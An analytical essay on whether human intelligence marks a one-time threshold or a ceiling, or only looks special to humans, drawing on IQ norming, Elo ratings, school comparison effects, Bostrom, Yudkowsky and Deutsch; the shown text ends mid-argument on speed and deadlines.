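# Is Human Intelligence a Special Threshold, or Does It Only Look Like One to Humans?

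## What it would mean for human intelligence to be special

Human intelligence is the collection of abilities with which people reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience. No other animal comes close to people in mathematics or language, which suggests that the human level may be special among minds in general. It might be a threshold that only one species has crossed, or a limit that no mind can greatly exceed. It could also be an ordinary stretch of a very long scale, which stands out to people only because they are on it. Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued over this and often talked past each other, partly because the question combines several questions, and partly because there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two minds are.

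### Below, above and between

The threshold claim is that humans crossed a boundary in kind that other animals did not, and that no comparable boundary lies above it. Computers offer a model of such a boundary. A pocket calculator can do only the operations built into it, but a machine that can store and run any program can carry out every computation that any other such machine can, given enough time and memory. Later computers are many millions of times faster than the first of these machines, but they cannot do any computation that the first ones could not also do with enough time and memory. Defenders of the threshold claim think that human minds took a similar step.

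The ceiling claim is that intelligence cannot go much beyond that of the ablest people. A width claim is about how much of the whole range of possible ability lies between the least and the most able people. Some writers think the share is tiny. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, draws a line on which the village idiot and Einstein stand almost side by side. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI progress, argues instead that people span a large range compared with the space below them. It does not address how far intelligence might extend above them.

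Any one of these claims can hold while the other two fail. For the early computers, only the threshold claim holds. They had crossed a real boundary, but there was enormous room beyond it, and they differed little from one another by the standard of what came later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Science AMA series*, an online question session, puts humanity in much the same position. He wrote that people are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and that they filled that niche because they got there first. His remark implies that starting such a civilization takes a minimum level of intelligence and that there is plenty of room above it, but leaves open whether there is a second boundary higher up.

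The ceiling claim could hold alone. Suppose that ability rises smoothly from worms through apes to people, and that heat and signal delays stop any thinking system from getting much further. People would then be clustered near the top without having crossed a threshold. In running, only the wide version of the width claim holds. By AI Impacts' figures, the fastest people run 100 metres twice as fast as mediocre runners, and a mile four times as fast. That spread is broad, but horses outrun everybody, and nobody thinks human running differs in kind from other animals' running.

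People often use evidence for one claim to argue for another. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is some evidence for the threshold claim, but it doesn't tell us how much more intelligent than humans a mind could be. Likewise, if nobody has ever outthought Newton or Einstein, that tells us about the best of the people born so far, not about the limit for all possible minds.

### Performance or learning

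Researchers mostly define intelligence in one of two ways. One is as performance across tasks. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this definition into a mathematical measure.

The other idea is efficiency of learning. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is a poor guide to intelligence, because designers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into a system or by giving the system as many examples as they like. He proposed judging intelligence by how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of built-in knowledge and experience. Everyday usage gives this view some support. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that people more commonly call a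 child gifted for learning fast than for being a "walking encyclopedia".

Chollet illustrates the point with a hypothetical program that stores a vast number of game situations, each paired with a good move. In a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one and uses that move. With enough entries it could play any video game well, but it would have gained almost nothing it could use elsewhere. OpenAI Five had some of the same weakness. It beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play, but within days of its public release, players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

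A person who meets one of the two definitions usually meets the other. Nobody is born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it superbly must have learnt it, and a person who can learn chess that well can probably learn many other things. Chollet argues that observers wrongly make the same inference about machines.

Legg and Hutter have a reply in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which calls adding resource limits to the definition "either superfluous, or wrong". They think all that matters is whether an agent performs well in a wide range of environments. Since that range includes situations nobody can wholly anticipate, the program with the table would do badly by their standard too. The remaining dispute is about efficiency. If one system needs a thousand times as much practice as another to reach the same all-round level, Legg and Hutter rate the two as equals and Chollet does not. *Definitional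 alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence, warns that a performance definition can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially, while a learning definition can end up measuring only aptitude at one class of puzzle.

Whether intelligence means performance or efficiency of learning affects what counts as evidence. A machine that beats the world champion at a game refutes the ceiling claim for performance at that game, but its win is weak evidence about efficiency of learning, since the machine may have needed many lifetimes of practice. The definition also affects where to look for a threshold. A modern engineer can do things that nobody could do 20,000 years ago, with much the same kind of brain, so human performance has risen greatly while the speed at which people learn has presumably changed far less. Someone who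 cares about performance may look for the decisive step in writing and science, while someone who cares about learning will look for it much earlier, in the brain.

### IQ as a rank

Intelligence tests measure performance on problems that the test-taker has not practised. *Binet’s Error* describes how psychologists build these tests. They collect questions that call for knowledge or reasoning and measure how easy each question is by the proportion of people who answer it correctly.

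A person's total on the test is still not an IQ. To get the IQ, scorers compare the total with those of a large sample of people of about the same age, find the person's rank, and convert the rank into a position on the bell curve. That position, *z*, is the number of standard deviations above or below the average, the standard deviation being the usual unit of spread in a population. Then

$$\text{IQ} = 100 + 15z$$

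At an IQ of 115, *z* is 1 and about one person in 6 scores higher. At 130 it is one in 44, at 145 one in 741, and at 160 roughly one in 31,600. Psychologists call such a score norm-referenced, which means it gives a person's rank among other people, not an amount of ability.

The top of the IQ scale works like the finishing order of a race, which is the same whether the winner finishes a second or an hour ahead of the next runner. In a population of eight billion, the highest rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195, whether the person who holds it is barely more able than the next person or a thousand times as able. The absence of people with an IQ of 300 therefore reflects the size of the population and doesn't support the ceiling claim.

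An IQ of 130 puts a person in about the top 2%, and an IQ of 100 puts a person in the middle, but the first score is not "30% more" than the second. The ratio of two IQ scores means nothing because the scale has no true zero. The psychologist Richard Haier (2014), in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, contrasts IQ points with inches and litres, where zero means none at all and 100 units are twice 50.

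Whether differences in IQ mean anything is more contentious. Russell Warne (2025), in *Measurement and IQ Score Properties*, written for the test vendor Riot IQ, agrees that the ratios are meaningless but treats IQ like the Celsius scale, so that the step from 80 to 90 is the same difference in intelligence as the step from 110 to 120. Haier disagrees, at least for changes in a person's score, and says a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as a rise from 133 to 136. Haier's caution looks safer. Scorers fit the raw totals to a bell curve whatever their original shape, so equal steps in IQ are equal steps in ability only if ability itself follows that curve. Nobody can check this from the scores, because the scoring method gives them that shape regardless.

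### The general factor

Charles Spearman found in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tests look. Without this pattern, a single number for intelligence would make little sense. The common factor that accounts for it is called the general factor, or *g*. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 sets of test results from the twentieth century and found a general factor in every one, including some from researchers who had claimed to find none. It accounted for around 40% of the differences between people. The rest came from strengths in broader areas such as memory or speed, from skill at particular tests, and from error and luck.

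Two separate batteries of tests also yield much the same *g*, so the factor isn't an artifact of the particular questions chosen. Its cause is still unknown, as Deary and colleagues say.

Psychologists compute *g* from differences between people, so an ability that everyone had to the same degree would contribute nothing to it, even if no other animal had that ability. This makes *g* the wrong measure for detecting any threshold that humans crossed together.

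### Chess ratings and the missing unit

Chess players have a measure that looks more like a scale of ability. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, comes from the results of games. If player A has the rating $R_A$ and player B the rating $R_B$, then A's expected score, meaning the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, including in *ArtifactArena* (2026), which uses the formula to rate things that AI models have built. Only the difference between two ratings matters, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no predictions. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (2026), a study of classical chess, makes the general point that game results determine neither the zero of such a scale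 nor the size of one point.

AI Impacts puts a beginner at about 800 and the world champion at about 2800. Every 400 points multiplies the stronger player's odds by 10, so the 2,000-point gap makes the champion a 100,000-to-1 favourite. Nobody has played that match, and the figure comes from chaining together many smaller gaps. In practice, weaker players do somewhat better against strong ones than the formula predicts.

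Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that "2,000 points better" and "100,000 times better" are two descriptions of the same gap between the champion and the beginner. Elo ratings are based on a simpler quantity, which statisticians call Bradley–Terry strength. The odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths, and Elo is the logarithm of strength, with some constants added to match an older chess rating system. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, and some researchers have concluded that progress in chess is merely linear. Ord says they could equally well have reported exponential progress, since the odds against a fixed opponent grew by a constant factor in each period.

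The table shows how much this matters for five players spaced evenly in Elo. It gives the share of the distance from beginner to champion that each has covered, calculated from the formula in three different units.

| Elo rating | In Elo points | In strength (odds) | In expected score against the beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1300 | 25% | 0.02% | 89% |
| 1800 | 50% | 0.3% | 99.4% |
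| 2300 | 75% | 5.6% | 99.97% |
| 2800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every column is based on the same games, but the position of a decent club player, rated 1800, depends on the scale. That player is halfway from the beginner to the champion in Elo points, barely above the beginner in odds, and almost level with the champion in results against the beginner.

Even whether there is a top can depend on the measure. Ord compares two ways of rating a machine's reliability, by the percentage of tasks it gets right and by how long it runs between failures. If a machine improves from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, its percentage approaches a limit of 100%. But its failures drop from one in 10 tasks to one in 100 to one in 1,000, and the number of tasks per failure can grow without limit.

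Intelligence as a whole is harder to measure than chess skill, because there is no agreed list of games to test it on. AI Impacts suggests measuring the distance between two levels of intelligence by how hard it would be to get a machine from one to the other, though it has no formal unit for that either. This measure would help in predicting how soon machines will overtake people, but would be of little use in predicting by how much the better mind would win.

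Changing the unit of measurement doesn't change who ranks above whom, so claims that depend only on order don't depend on the unit. The threshold claim is about a difference in kind, so it can rest on what people can do and other animals cannot do at all. The strongest form of the ceiling claim, that no possible mind outranks the ablest people, needs only an order. The weaker claim that no possible mind is much above them does need a unit, and so does every width claim. Suppose a chess program has a rating of 3600. The gap between a human beginner and the human champion is 71% of the gap between the beginner and the program when measured in Elo points, but only 1% when measured in odds of winning.

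## The case that brilliance is judged only against other people

Yudkowsky's picture of the village idiot almost beside Einstein is a claim about how wide the range of human intelligence is, but it gives no unit for measuring that width. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model* (2008), he contrasts two lines. The first shows intelligence as people meet it in everyday life, and runs from the village idiot, an old stock figure for someone of very low ability, to Einstein. The second has a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein bunched near its left end, with the last two nearly touching, and continues a long way to the right.

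He calls the everyday line parochial because people deal socially only with other people. Every mind they judge lies between the village idiot and Einstein, so those two seem like the ends of the scale.

Yudkowsky puts the two men close together because their brains are built alike. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he calls any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either, he says, and a chimpanzee could not tell the two men apart. He also doubts that Einstein's brain was well suited to physics. Evolution shaped human brains for hunting and for arguing over who gets the meat, and most people need all their concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. He compares Einstein's physics to the fastest car ever built out of jelly, which would be a wonderful feat but wouldn't show how fast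 cars can go.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, saw the drawing at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a Stanford University conference about machines that surpass people, where he was a speaker. According to Yudkowsky, he said, "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." An attendee's report, *Is the singularity near?* (2006), counts him among the less hostile sceptics and praises his call for much more rigorous discussion.

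Yudkowsky gives no reason for the remark and puts it down to a cultural gap. At twelve he had come across the idea of a computer the size of a planet, and the right-hand end of his scale was for minds like that. He admits that this is arguing from fiction. He also reports an observation by Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, that some academics who discuss enhanced humans seem to have a third line in mind. It spaces out, in order, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot, an average person, a professor, a "transhuman" and Einstein, which puts even the enhanced human below Einstein.

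Neither man had measured anything, but there is evidence about how people form impressions of ability, and some of the best comes from schools.

### Pupils and their classmates

Since the 1980s the psychologist Herbert Marsh and others have studied the big-fish-little-pond effect. Of two equally able pupils, the one at the stronger school tends to have the lower opinion of her own ability.

*Psychological comparison processes and self-concept* (Marsh, Parker and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 485,490 pupils in 18,292 schools across 68 countries and regions. The data came from the 2012 round of PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. Pupils sat tests in mathematics, reading and science, and rated themselves on five statements such as "I learn mathematics quickly". The researchers predicted each pupil's self-rating from the pupil's own scores, the school's average and the country's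 average, with every measure in standard deviations of individual pupils.

Each standard deviation in a pupil's own mathematics score raised the self-rating by 0.91 standard deviations. Each standard deviation in the school's average lowered it by 0.50, and each in the country's average lowered it by 0.33. So if two pupils in the same country have the same score, but one attends a school whose average is a standard deviation higher, the model predicts that pupil's self-rating will be half a standard deviation lower. The school effect was negative in all 68 places, and it was no weaker for the most able pupils, even though they are near the top of any class.

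Suppose every pupil in a country improved by a standard deviation in mathematics and nothing else changed. Based on those three figures, each pupil's own higher score would raise their self-rating by 0.91, but the higher school and country averages would lower it by 0.83, leaving a rise of 0.08. The exact figure deserves little trust because it is extrapolated from a comparison of different pupils at one moment, but it suggests that pupils across a whole country could get much better at mathematics and hardly feel any cleverer.

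The size of the effect varies between studies. Marsh and Hau (2003), in *Big-fish-little-pond effect on academic self-concept*, found an average of −0.20 among 103,558 pupils in 26 countries. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *The Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effect on Academic Self-Concept*, pooled 33 studies with nearly 1.28 million participants and found an average of −0.28. But the effect is almost always negative, as it was in 190 of 191 national samples over four rounds of PISA.

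Huguet, Dumas and colleagues (2009), in *Clarifying the relationships between the Big-Fish-Little-Pond Effect (BFLPE) and social comparison*, found that stronger schools no longer lowered pupils' self-ratings once they controlled for how pupils compared themselves with their class. This suggests that the comparison lowers self-ratings, rather than some other feature of stronger schools, such as harsher marking.

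All these pupils were judging themselves, and nobody asked them how far apart two minds are. The studies show that the people around us affect what we count as average. Yudkowsky claims that they also determine what we count as the lowest and highest, which is plausible but goes beyond the school data.

### Tests that keep what separates people

Psychologists' tests don't correct for this, because test designers build in the same comparison on purpose. James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, explained in Education Week (2001) that American achievement tests follow the pattern of the Army Alpha, an intelligence test that the US Army used in the First World War to pick out potential officers. Such tests have to rank people, so their scores must spread out.

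He wrote in Edutopia that the questions that spread scores most are those that about half of the test-takers get right. If 100 people try a question and 50 get it right, the question separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of people. If 99 get it right, it separates only 99 pairs. If everyone gets it right, it separates no pairs, so a designer who wants a ranking will drop it.

Suppose that, of 1,000 mental tasks, every adult can do 900, including following a conversation and planning a meal, and nobody can do the hardest 50. People differ only on the remaining 50, of which the weakest adult can do none and the ablest can do all. A test designer would keep only those 50, so the weakest adult would score 0% and the ablest 100%, even though the weakest can do 900 of the original tasks and the ablest 950.

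Publishers also reset the scale as people change. Through much of the twentieth century, each generation did better on IQ tests than the one before, a trend psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) reports that scores in the United States rose about 3 IQ points a decade, and that publishers now re-norm their tests every 10 to 15 years by giving them to a new sample and setting that sample's average at 100.

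If scores rise 3 points a decade, someone who scores 100 today would score about 115 against norms from 50 years ago. The same answers would move that person from the middle of the population to roughly the top sixth. The choice of norms can affect whether a defendant in the United States may be executed, because the Supreme Court banned the execution of people with an intellectual disability in 2002, and that diagnosis depends partly on IQ. Since that ruling, courts have typically adjusted scores from tests with old norms.

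The rise in IQ scores may be slowing. Winter and colleagues studied 186 people aged 16 to 90 and a separate group of 98 sixteen-year-olds, all of whom had taken both the newest Wechsler test for adults and an older Wechsler test. The difference came to 1.2 points a decade in both groups. The samples are small and include no younger children. In some countries the rise had stopped earlier. *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise* describes stagnation in Norway and Sweden, and a Danish average that peaked in the early 1990s and then fell.

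The average IQ on a newly normed test is 100 whether the population has become better or worse at the questions, so psychologists know about the Flynn effect only because they compared old tests with new ones.

### Small differences and large rewards

Income and fame also shape people's sense of who is far more talented than others. Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explained why these can exaggerate differences in talent. If one surgeon saves 10% more lives than the others, most patients would pay well over 10% more to have that surgeon operate, since several slightly worse operations do not add up to one good one. Technology adds a second effect in entertainment by letting one performance serve any number of people.

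Suppose one soprano is slightly better than another. When opera is only performed live, each fills a 1,000-seat hall at $10 a ticket and earns $10,000 a night, because the better one can sing in only one hall at a time. Then both make recordings, which sell for $10 each and cost almost nothing to copy. A million listeners each want one recording of the role, and since the price is the same, 95% of them buy the better singer's. She earns $9.5 million and her rival earns $500,000. Their incomes were equal when they sang live, and now one earns 19 times as much as the other with no change in how well either sings.

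The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis quotes Rosen's remark that "most consumers would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences" between performers whose incomes are far apart. The economist Robert Frank applies the same reasoning to chief executives. At a company that earns $10 billion a year, one good enough to raise earnings by 3% is worth another $300 million. Similarly, in science most of the credit for a discovery goes to whoever publishes first, and a rival who would have made the same discovery a year later gets little.

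Rosen's model shows that large differences in reward are a bad measure of differences in talent, but not that the differences in talent are small. Economists still ask how much of the spread in earnings comes from ability, and Autor's lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities* (2026) open the topic with this question.

### Whether Magnus Carlsen is good at chess

Chess is one of the few activities in which people can compare their champions with something other than people. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player in history, is not good at chess. The best programs play far better than he does, and such a program isn't particularly hard to write with modern computers. They conclude that people in general are bad at chess and that Carlsen is much less bad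 than most.

The paper, which Yann LeCun co-wrote, links this to Moravec's paradox, the observation that walking is easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is the other way round. Evolution made people good at the skills that kept them alive, and chess was not one of them. LeCun and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind disagree about the paper's larger claim, that human intelligence is not general at all.

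By the Elo formula, a champion rated 2800 would score about one point in every hundred games against a program rated 3600. That is strong evidence for one half of Yudkowsky's picture, that the best human result at chess is nowhere near the best possible one. It is weaker evidence for the other half, that all humans stand close together, because how wide the human range looks depends on the scale. In Elo points, a beginner is further from the champion than the champion is from the program. In Bradley–Terry strength, the champion is much closer to the beginner than to the program, since a beginner with a strength of 1 would face a champion at 100,000 and a program at 10 million.

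Chess is also only one game, and people invented it rather than evolving to play it. They might be closer to the limit at something evolution prepared them for, such as reading a face. The record of how machines crossed the human range in other tasks is a better test than one example.

### The first species to build a civilisation

The arguments so far are about why people overrate the most brilliant among them. Bostrom argues that people in general should expect to rank low on the scale of intelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he repeats his view that humanity is probably the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation, and adds that people are not "in any sense optimally adapted" to that role.

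The argument is that evolution raises intelligence slowly, and a species starts a civilisation soon after it becomes capable of doing so. Civilisation then develops too fast for the species to evolve much further. When its members begin to wonder how intelligent they are, they are still close to the minimum needed to start a civilisation. A commenter on a post by DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, compares human beings with the first amphibian to crawl onto a beach with primitive lungs. Later animals became far better at living on land.

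The argument depends on the word "soon". If ability rises at a rate $r$, and a species waits for a time $d$ between reaching the minimum and starting a civilisation, then

$$\text{height above the minimum} = r \times d$$

and this is small only if the wait was short or evolution had slowed down.

The wait between ability and achievement seems to have been long. Fossils and DNA suggest that people with modern anatomy appeared about 300,000 years ago, but complex tools and art appeared only 50,000 to 65,000 years ago. *Evolution's 'great leap forward'* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2020), which gives these dates, concludes that brains probably became modern before cultures did. Farming began later still, within roughly the last 12,000 years. It arose independently in the Near East, the Americas and elsewhere, among peoples whose ancestors had separated long before. The simplest explanation is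 that they had all inherited the necessary ability from common ancestors who did not farm.

If so, something other than intelligence held civilisation back. Climate may not explain the delay. An article in The Conversation points out that earlier warm periods, around 125,000, 200,000 and 325,000 years ago, did not lead to farming. It suggests that people could have farmed but saw no reason to, since farming meant more work and less leisure than foraging. On this account, human ancestors may have passed the minimum long before anyone farmed, and nobody knows how far modern humans exceed it.

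Bostrom's side has two replies. First, the people of those earlier warm periods may have looked modern without thinking like modern people, since a skull preserves the shape of a brain but not its wiring. Second, even if human ancestors reached the minimum 300,000 years ago, their ability may have risen little since then. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about 7 million years ago, and if ability has risen steadily since the split, only about 4% of the rise came after the minimum was reached. A steady rise is a guess, as is any assumption that puts humanity far above the minimum.

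I think a weaker form of the argument survives. Being the first to build a civilisation doesn't suggest that humans are the best possible at it, and evolution doesn't maximise intelligence. The essay *Plenty of Room Above Us* similarly calls the human level an accident of things like the size of skull that fits through a birth canal. The stronger claim, that humans are barely intelligent enough to build a civilisation, can't be supported without a date for when their ancestors first could have built one, and no such date exists.

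### The argument step by step

Put together, the case looks like this:

1. People form their sense of how far apart two minds are by comparing people with other people.
2. Comparison within a group makes differences inside the group look large, whatever their size on a scale that covers other minds too.
3. The feeling that Einstein stands near the top of all possible intelligence is therefore no evidence that he does.
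4. All human brains have nearly the same design, and minds of similar design have similar ability.
5. The village idiot and Einstein are therefore close together on the full scale.
6. Human beings were the first species able to build a civilisation, and nothing pushed their intelligence towards the highest possible level.
7. There is therefore probably a great deal of room above Einstein.

The first three steps are sound, with one correction. Comparison with other people makes impressions unreliable, but it doesn't always inflate them. Another commenter on DragonGod's post notes that people with degrees often spend nearly all their time with other people who have degrees, and are astonished when a survey finds that most adults can't solve some simple problem. They had seen only part of the human range. IQ can also hide differences at the top of the scale, where it shows only that one person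 ranks above another.

In the first version of the invented list of 1,000 tasks, people ranged from 900 tasks to 950, a twentieth of the list. Suppose instead that the least able adult can do only 10 of the tasks and the most able can do all 1,000, so that people span almost the whole list. A test designer would again discard the tasks that don't separate people and turn everyone's rank on the rest into an IQ. The IQ scores could be identical in the two cases, so nobody could tell from them which case is real.

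This is why an argument about calibration can't justify the move from step 3 to step 5. Holm and Banerjee (2024), in *Intelligence in animals, humans and machines*, call for a change like the one Copernicus brought about, away from a view that puts human beings at the centre. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the difficulty. Copernicus's system, published in 1543, gave astronomers good reason to distrust the impression that the stars are nearby, but it did not establish how far away they are. Nobody measured the distance to a star until 1838.

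Yudkowsky tries to use brain design as the missing measurement, but this part of the case is weak. Mice also have a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so a list of shared parts would place a mouse next to Einstein too. His better argument is that human brains differ much less from each other than from a chimpanzee's. This is surely true of their structure, but it doesn't follow that human abilities are similarly close, because a small change in design sometimes causes a large change in performance. Humans, for example, have travelled to the Moon with brains that are in many ways enlarged versions of a chimpanzee's.

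Hofstadter may have been thinking of performance. The village idiot and Einstein can both hold a conversation and the chimpanzee cannot, so a scale based on that task would look something like Yudkowsky's line. If the task is to find a new theory of gravity, Einstein is far to the right, because the chimpanzee and the village idiot both fail. Each man could be correct about his own scale. To choose between them, we would need to measure how much people's abilities differ and decide which abilities count.

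The last two steps do not depend on step 5. Even if people span a wide range of ability, the range above them can be wider, as it is in chess. For intelligence in general, the case removes the usual reason for putting the top of the scale at Einstein, but gives no reason to put it in any other particular place.

### Ranking minds above one's own

Yudkowsky's remark that a chimpanzee could not tell Einstein from the village idiot is a problem for his own drawing. If no observer can rank minds above its own, humans can say nothing about the part of the line to the right of Einstein. Someone in the LessWrong discussion asked what a human would observe if there were things that no human could grasp.

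One way to compare players who are better than any human is by their results. A spectator who knows only the rules of chess can see who gave checkmate. Two programs rated 3600 and 3800 would look almost the same against a human champion rated 2800, because the Elo formula predicts that they would score about 99.0% and 99.7% of the points. But if they played each other, the stronger one should score about 76 points out of 100, which is too large a margin to be luck. The spectator can therefore rank them without understanding their moves. This requires the strong players to play each other under rules that leave no doubt about who won.

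Even the chimpanzee may be better able to tell people's abilities apart than Yudkowsky allows. It could not follow a conversation about physics, but if two people took turns trying to open locked boxes of fruit, it could see which of them got the fruit out.

Proofs and other checkable answers can be judged without an opponent. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Cole showed that $2^{67} - 1$, a number with 21 digits, is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said finding the factors took him three years of Sundays. Anyone can confirm them with one long multiplication. Longer proofs are harder to check by hand, but once someone has written one out in full formal detail, a simple program can check that each line follows from the ones before.

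The person who sets the problem does not have to be able to solve it, either. She can multiply two very large primes on an ordinary computer and ask a solver to find them from the product alone. She already knows the answer, but working it out may be beyond any human. By using longer and longer primes, she can set increasingly hard problems, going well past her own ability, and see how far each solver gets.

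*The GRoNC* (Timmerman, De Bildt and Urban, 2025), a set of guidelines for test developers, calls a score of this kind criterion-referenced because it compares a performance with a specified level instead of with other people's performances. A mind that solves every problem another mind solves, and more, ranks higher on that set of problems regardless of who is judging.

The method works only for tasks in which an answer is much easier to check than to find, and it produces a ranking without measuring the size of the gaps. Factoring also requires very little of what people usually mean by intelligence. There is no quick way to check a peace plan or a theory of why Rome fell, and an observer who can't follow the reasoning may have to wait years to find out whether it was any good.

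## The case that people crossed a one-time threshold

Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence extends far past Einstein, and he thinks the minds at that end would stand above people roughly as people stand above chimpanzees. David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks no mind could stand above people in that way. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people can understand anything that can be understood. Another mind might think faster or remember more, but it could not grasp anything that people never could. If he is right, there is a boundary somewhere between the chimpanzee and the village idiot, and no similar boundary above it.

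### What a universal machine can do

Deutsch starts from work that Alan Turing published in 1936. Turing wanted to know exactly what a person can calculate by following rules, so he described a simple machine that can do the same calculations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains, the machine has an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. It scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of states. A fixed table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next for each combination of state and symbol.

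One of the encyclopedia's examples adds 3 and 4. The tape has four 1s for 3, then a 0, then five 1s for 4. Each number gets an extra 1 so that zero has a mark of its own. The machine erases the first 1, moves right to the 0 and changes it to a 1, then goes back and erases another 1 from the left end. That leaves eight 1s, which stand for 7.

A table of this kind is only a finite list of symbols, so it can itself go on a tape. Turing used this fact to design a universal machine, which has one unchanging table and can do the work of any other machine. Its tape holds the other machine's table, that machine's data and a note of its current state. The universal machine then repeats four steps:

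1. Read the noted state and the symbol that the other machine would be scanning.
2. Find the row of the copied table that matches both.
3. Write the symbol given in that row and mark the new position.
4. Note the new state and start again.

A universal machine can add or play chess, depending on whether its tape holds an adding table or a chess program. Modern computers are universal machines except that their memory is finite. Deutsch told Walker, in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, that this includes the chip in his washing machine. Manufacturers used to build special circuits for washing machines, until it became cheaper to program a general-purpose chip.

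A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can follow the same four steps, so people are universal too. Following them takes very little intelligence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, the methods Turing had in mind require "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from the person carrying them out.

### From computing to understanding

Deutsch's argument from universal machines to human understanding goes roughly like this:

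1. A brain is a physical object, and a universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical object.
2. Whatever an alien or artificial mind does, a universal computer could therefore do by running the right program.
3. The human brain is universal, so with enough time and memory it could run that program.
4. People could therefore understand anything that any other mind understands.

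Step 1 goes beyond Turing's 1936 argument, which was about people calculating by rote. Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that Turing's thesis gives no support to the view that minds work by computation. Deutsch relies on a stronger principle about physics, which he proposed in 1985. Nobody has found a physical process that clearly violates it.

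Step 4 is weaker, because people can carry out a program without understanding what it is about. Suppose an alien understands some theory, and somebody prints out the program its brain runs. A clerk could work through the printout for millions of years without a mistake and finish with no idea what the theory was. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese without knowing a word of the language.

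Deutsch would answer that the clerk has the program on paper, but it needs to be in the clerk's head, as the clerk's own thoughts. He sees no obstacle to that in the brain's hardware. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a podcast interview with Harris (2016), he said the same is probably true of a chimpanzee's brain. He guesses that fine enough surgery could give it the knowledge that would make the animal a person, though he thinks it would be very immoral to try.

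This answer creates a problem for the threshold claim. If a chimpanzee's brain is also universal in Turing's sense, then that universality doesn't separate people from chimpanzees, and the boundary must be in the software. Deutsch agrees, and calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they run a program that can create any explanation there is. He thinks this ability arrived in a single jump. But Turing could prove that universal machines exist because he had defined his machines exactly. Nobody has defined an explainer as exactly, so there is no comparable proof that the ability to explain is all or nothing.

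In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel tested the idea on animals and on people who struggle with simple tasks. He described a cat that climbs onto a countertop and leaps at a door handle to open the door, though it has never seen another cat do so. Patel thought this looked like a limited form of creativity. Deutsch attributed it to an inherited program for getting through branches and undergrowth, which is flexible enough to work in a kitchen. He said a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself, because it has no program for making things briefly worse to get free. Deutsch may be right about both animals, but his explanation could fit almost any clever act by an animal, so it is hard to see what observation would count against it.

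Patel also cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, where people have trouble finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked whether they could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that, brain damage aside, nothing in their hardware prevents it. They would first have to acquire the necessary culture, much as an English speaker would have to want to know Mandarin enough to do the work of learning it. When Harris asked him to imagine a world in which nobody could follow Turing, Deutsch replied that this had been the situation for nearly all of human existence, because people had the capacity for science but their cultures kept them from using it.

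The long delay between the first modern skulls and the first farms fits that answer. However, the answer commits Deutsch to the view that differences in ability between healthy adults come from what they have learnt, or wanted to learn, not from limits in their brains. That is an empirical claim, and his argument from computation doesn't establish it.

### When slow means never

Deutsch always adds that speed and memory are exceptions, and they are large ones. Take a calculation of $10^{15}$ elementary steps. A person who did one step a second, day and night, would need

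$$\frac{10^{15}\ \text{seconds}}{3.16 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds per year}} \approx 32\ \text{million years}$$

A computer that does a billion steps a second would need about 12 days. Both are universal and can do the calculation "in principle".

If all eight billion people on Earth took an equal share of the work, they would finish in about 35 hours, but only if the shares were independent, as when each person adds up a different column of figures. If every step depends on the result of the previous step, eight billion people would take as long as one person.

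So a difference in speed becomes a difference in what can be done at all when the work can't be divided and there is a deadline. If a task takes $N$ steps in sequence, a mind that does $s$ steps a second can finish it within a time $D$ only if

$$\frac{N}{s} \le D$$

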